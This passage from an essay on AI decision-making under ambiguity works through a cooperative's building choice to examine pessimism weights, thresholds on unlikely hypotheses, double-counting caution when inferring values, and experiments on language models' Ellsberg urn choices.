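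A high minimum also causes a problem at the other end of the scale. If α is 1, a single mistaken hypothesis under which every building plan scores −10,000 can stop the cooperative from building anything.

The other limit is on which hypotheses can set the worst and best cases. Suppose the AI excludes those with a probability below 1% from this role but still counts them in the expected value. The marble hypothesis then has almost no effect. The memorial hypothesis lowers A to about 37 points, so an AI with the American values uses the car park, but it would build on the orchard if α were below about 0.53. This rule works much better than a minimum α because the AI takes the memorial seriously without letting it dominate, and the principals' attitude matters again.

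It has two weaknesses. First, the result can change abruptly at the threshold. If the marble hypothesis gives its top-ranked plan 714 points, raising the hypothesis's probability from 0.9% to 1.1% lifts the plan's overall score from about −96 to about 49, enough to beat the orchard plan. Second, the result depends on how the AI divides up its hypotheses. A 2% chance that the members want marble counts towards the extremes, but it stops counting if the AI splits it into four colours of marble at 0.5% each. Averaging over a bad tail, one of the methods described earlier, avoids some of this.

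So the reply succeeds in part. A developer can prevent the worst results of copying the measured attitude, but the protection comes entirely from the threshold or the minimum, which the developer has to justify by the likely errors and the harm they would do. The principals' α then settles only the choices that are still close after those limits are applied.

### Counting caution twice

So far the hypotheses' scores have been treated as accurate descriptions of what the members might want. In practice, an AI would learn many of these scores from people's choices, which may already reflect a dislike of ambiguity.

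Suppose a member was deciding whether to approve a drainage scheme. It would gain 100 points if the trees survived and lose a certain number if they died. Doing nothing would score 0. Her best estimate was a 10% chance that the trees would die, but she didn't trust it, and she was exactly undecided. Her α is 0.56 and her δ is 0.40, so she acted as though the chance were 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 28.4%. For her to be undecided, losing the trees must have been worth −252 points to her.

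An AI that assumes she is neutral will reach a different figure, −900, because with a 10% chance of the loss, a neutral person would be undecided only if the loss were worth that much. The table shows how the AI would score the scheme for her if it came up again.

| What the AI assumed about her when it learned her values | Inferred loss | Score if the AI is neutral | Score if the AI uses her α and δ |
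|---|---|---|---|
| She is neutral | −900 | 0 | −184 |
| She has an α of 0.56 and a δ of 0.40 | −252 | 65 | 0 |

The two zeros match her own view, since she was undecided about the scheme. An AI that infers her values as if she were neutral and then adds her pessimism counts her caution twice, so it firmly rejects the scheme. An AI that makes the same inference but stays neutral gets this scheme right, but only because its inflated estimate of her loss offsets its lack of pessimism. If a tree surgeon established that the chance really was 10%, she would approve the scheme at once, because with known odds it is worth 65 points to her. The neutral AI would still be undecided, because it would still overestimate the loss.

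The remedy is to infer caution and values together, as risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is meant to do. That may take a great deal of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that follow expected utility with some random error, and tried to recover their beliefs and values from their choices. The two were hard to separate, because different combinations of beliefs and values could explain the choices about equally well. Replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with choices that had known odds, which should help in principle, shrank the margin of error on the agents' values by less than 1%. A pessimism weight would be one more unknown to infer.

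Measured attitudes could instead help the AI interpret people's past choices. If a member's α and δ carried over from her bets to her decisions about trees, the AI could use them to correct for her caution and better estimate what she values. Even a developer who wants a neutral AI would then have a reason to measure these attitudes.

### What language models choose without special training

Language models learn from human writing, and then usually from people's ratings of their answers, so they might have an attitude to ambiguity before a developer adds one. Adding one would then be another way to count caution twice. Several experiments have tested them on versions of Ellsberg's choice.

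*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, most of them small. A typical question offered a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and another with 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. Drawing red from either urn won the same prize, such as $30. Tak and colleagues varied the prize and the wording, and randomized the order of the options. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do.

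There were exceptions. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but it was largely following the order of the options. Qwen3-8B was erratic, and its answers differed greatly depending on whether it reasoned first. When the smaller Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it followed expected value closely in bets with known odds and showed little aversion to losses, so its preference for the known urn doesn't seem to be part of a general caution. That preference was also easy to shift. Telling the model to act sad made it slightly more averse to ambiguity, while altering its internal activations in a direction associated with sadness made it less averse.

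Only red won in this experiment, so the models may simply have expected fewer red balls than black ones in the unknown urn. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking about both colours, with a $20 prize. They put the question 100 times to each of four large models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Every model gave the ambiguity-averse answer every time. In the American survey, only about half of the respondents chose the known box in a similar bet.

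These rates measure how consistent the models are, but not how averse they are to ambiguity. By the scoring rule, an AI with an α of 0.51 would choose the known urn every time, and so would one with an α of 1. Tak and colleagues also had the models always produce their most probable answer, which would make a slight preference look unanimous. Neither experiment required a model to accept worse odds to avoid ambiguity, and Bini and colleagues didn't offer "indifferent" as an answer. A neutral model that broke ties in favour of the known urn would look the same as a strongly averse one. To estimate α, an experimenter would have to lower the known urn's odds until the model switched, as in the surveys of people.

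Helzner also gave Ellsberg-style bets to two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 300 choices in each condition. The bets paid between $0 and $3 and had three levels of ambiguity. The aim was to measure how closely the models' choices followed expected utility. The statistical method assumes that a model has a definite probability for every event, so it can't detect ambiguity aversion. *From Insurance to Urns*, an online account of the research, also distinguishes between using Ellsberg's bets and testing for ambiguity aversion.

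### Why an urn question reveals little about values

A model may have learned what people usually say about Ellsberg's urns from the textbooks and articles that have discussed them for over 60 years. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed that models readily imitate reports of this kind. They gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The summaries gave estimates ranging from 1.07 to 1.96 times the weight of a gain. The higher the estimate, the more loss-averse the models' choices were, even though the research described loss aversion as a bias.

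That experiment didn't involve ambiguity, and the prompt told the models to use only the text they had been given, which may have encouraged copying. Still, we would expect a near-unanimous preference for the known urn if models were repeating a famous result. Their attitudes to risk are much less uniform. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people in one gambling task, while Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o4-mini were strongly risk-seeking.

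A model's choices can also differ from its apparent beliefs. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had models choose between a safe asset and a risky one after showing them irrelevant images. Pleasant images made them choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed the probabilities they gave for its success. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares 20 models and reports that conversational models' risky choices depended on the order of the options and on whether the question mentioned gains or losses, while reasoning models' choices did not.

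Even a reliable answer about urns would not show whether the AI can do the hardest part of its task, which is noticing that it doesn't know how the members feel about the orchard. The urn question includes the fact that the mixture is unknown, but the cooperative's emails don't mention that the members' feelings are unknown. A model could choose the known urn a hundred times out of a hundred and still build on the orchard, because it had read the emails as a plain request for flats and never considered another interpretation. Avoiding the orchard would also mean giving up most of the flats, while a model gives up nothing by avoiding the unknown urn.

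A better test would use a task like the cooperative's. The experimenter could give a model the emails, ask how likely it is that the members treasure the orchard, and then vary the value of the car park plan until the model switches plans. If the car park plan is worth *c* points at the switch, the model is acting as though the orchard hypothesis had a probability of (100 − *c*) ÷ 200. The experimenter would also need a version that gives the model the probability, to separate ambiguity aversion from ordinary caution.

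Suppose a model's stated probability was 10%, but it switched when the car park plan was worth 43 points. It would be acting as if the probability were about 28%, much like an average American, before anyone had given it a human weight. If the developer then took 28% as the model's estimate and applied the American α and δ to it, the figure would rise to about 39%. The orchard plan would fall to about 21 points, and the AI would choose the car park on behalf of people whose own attitude favours the orchard.
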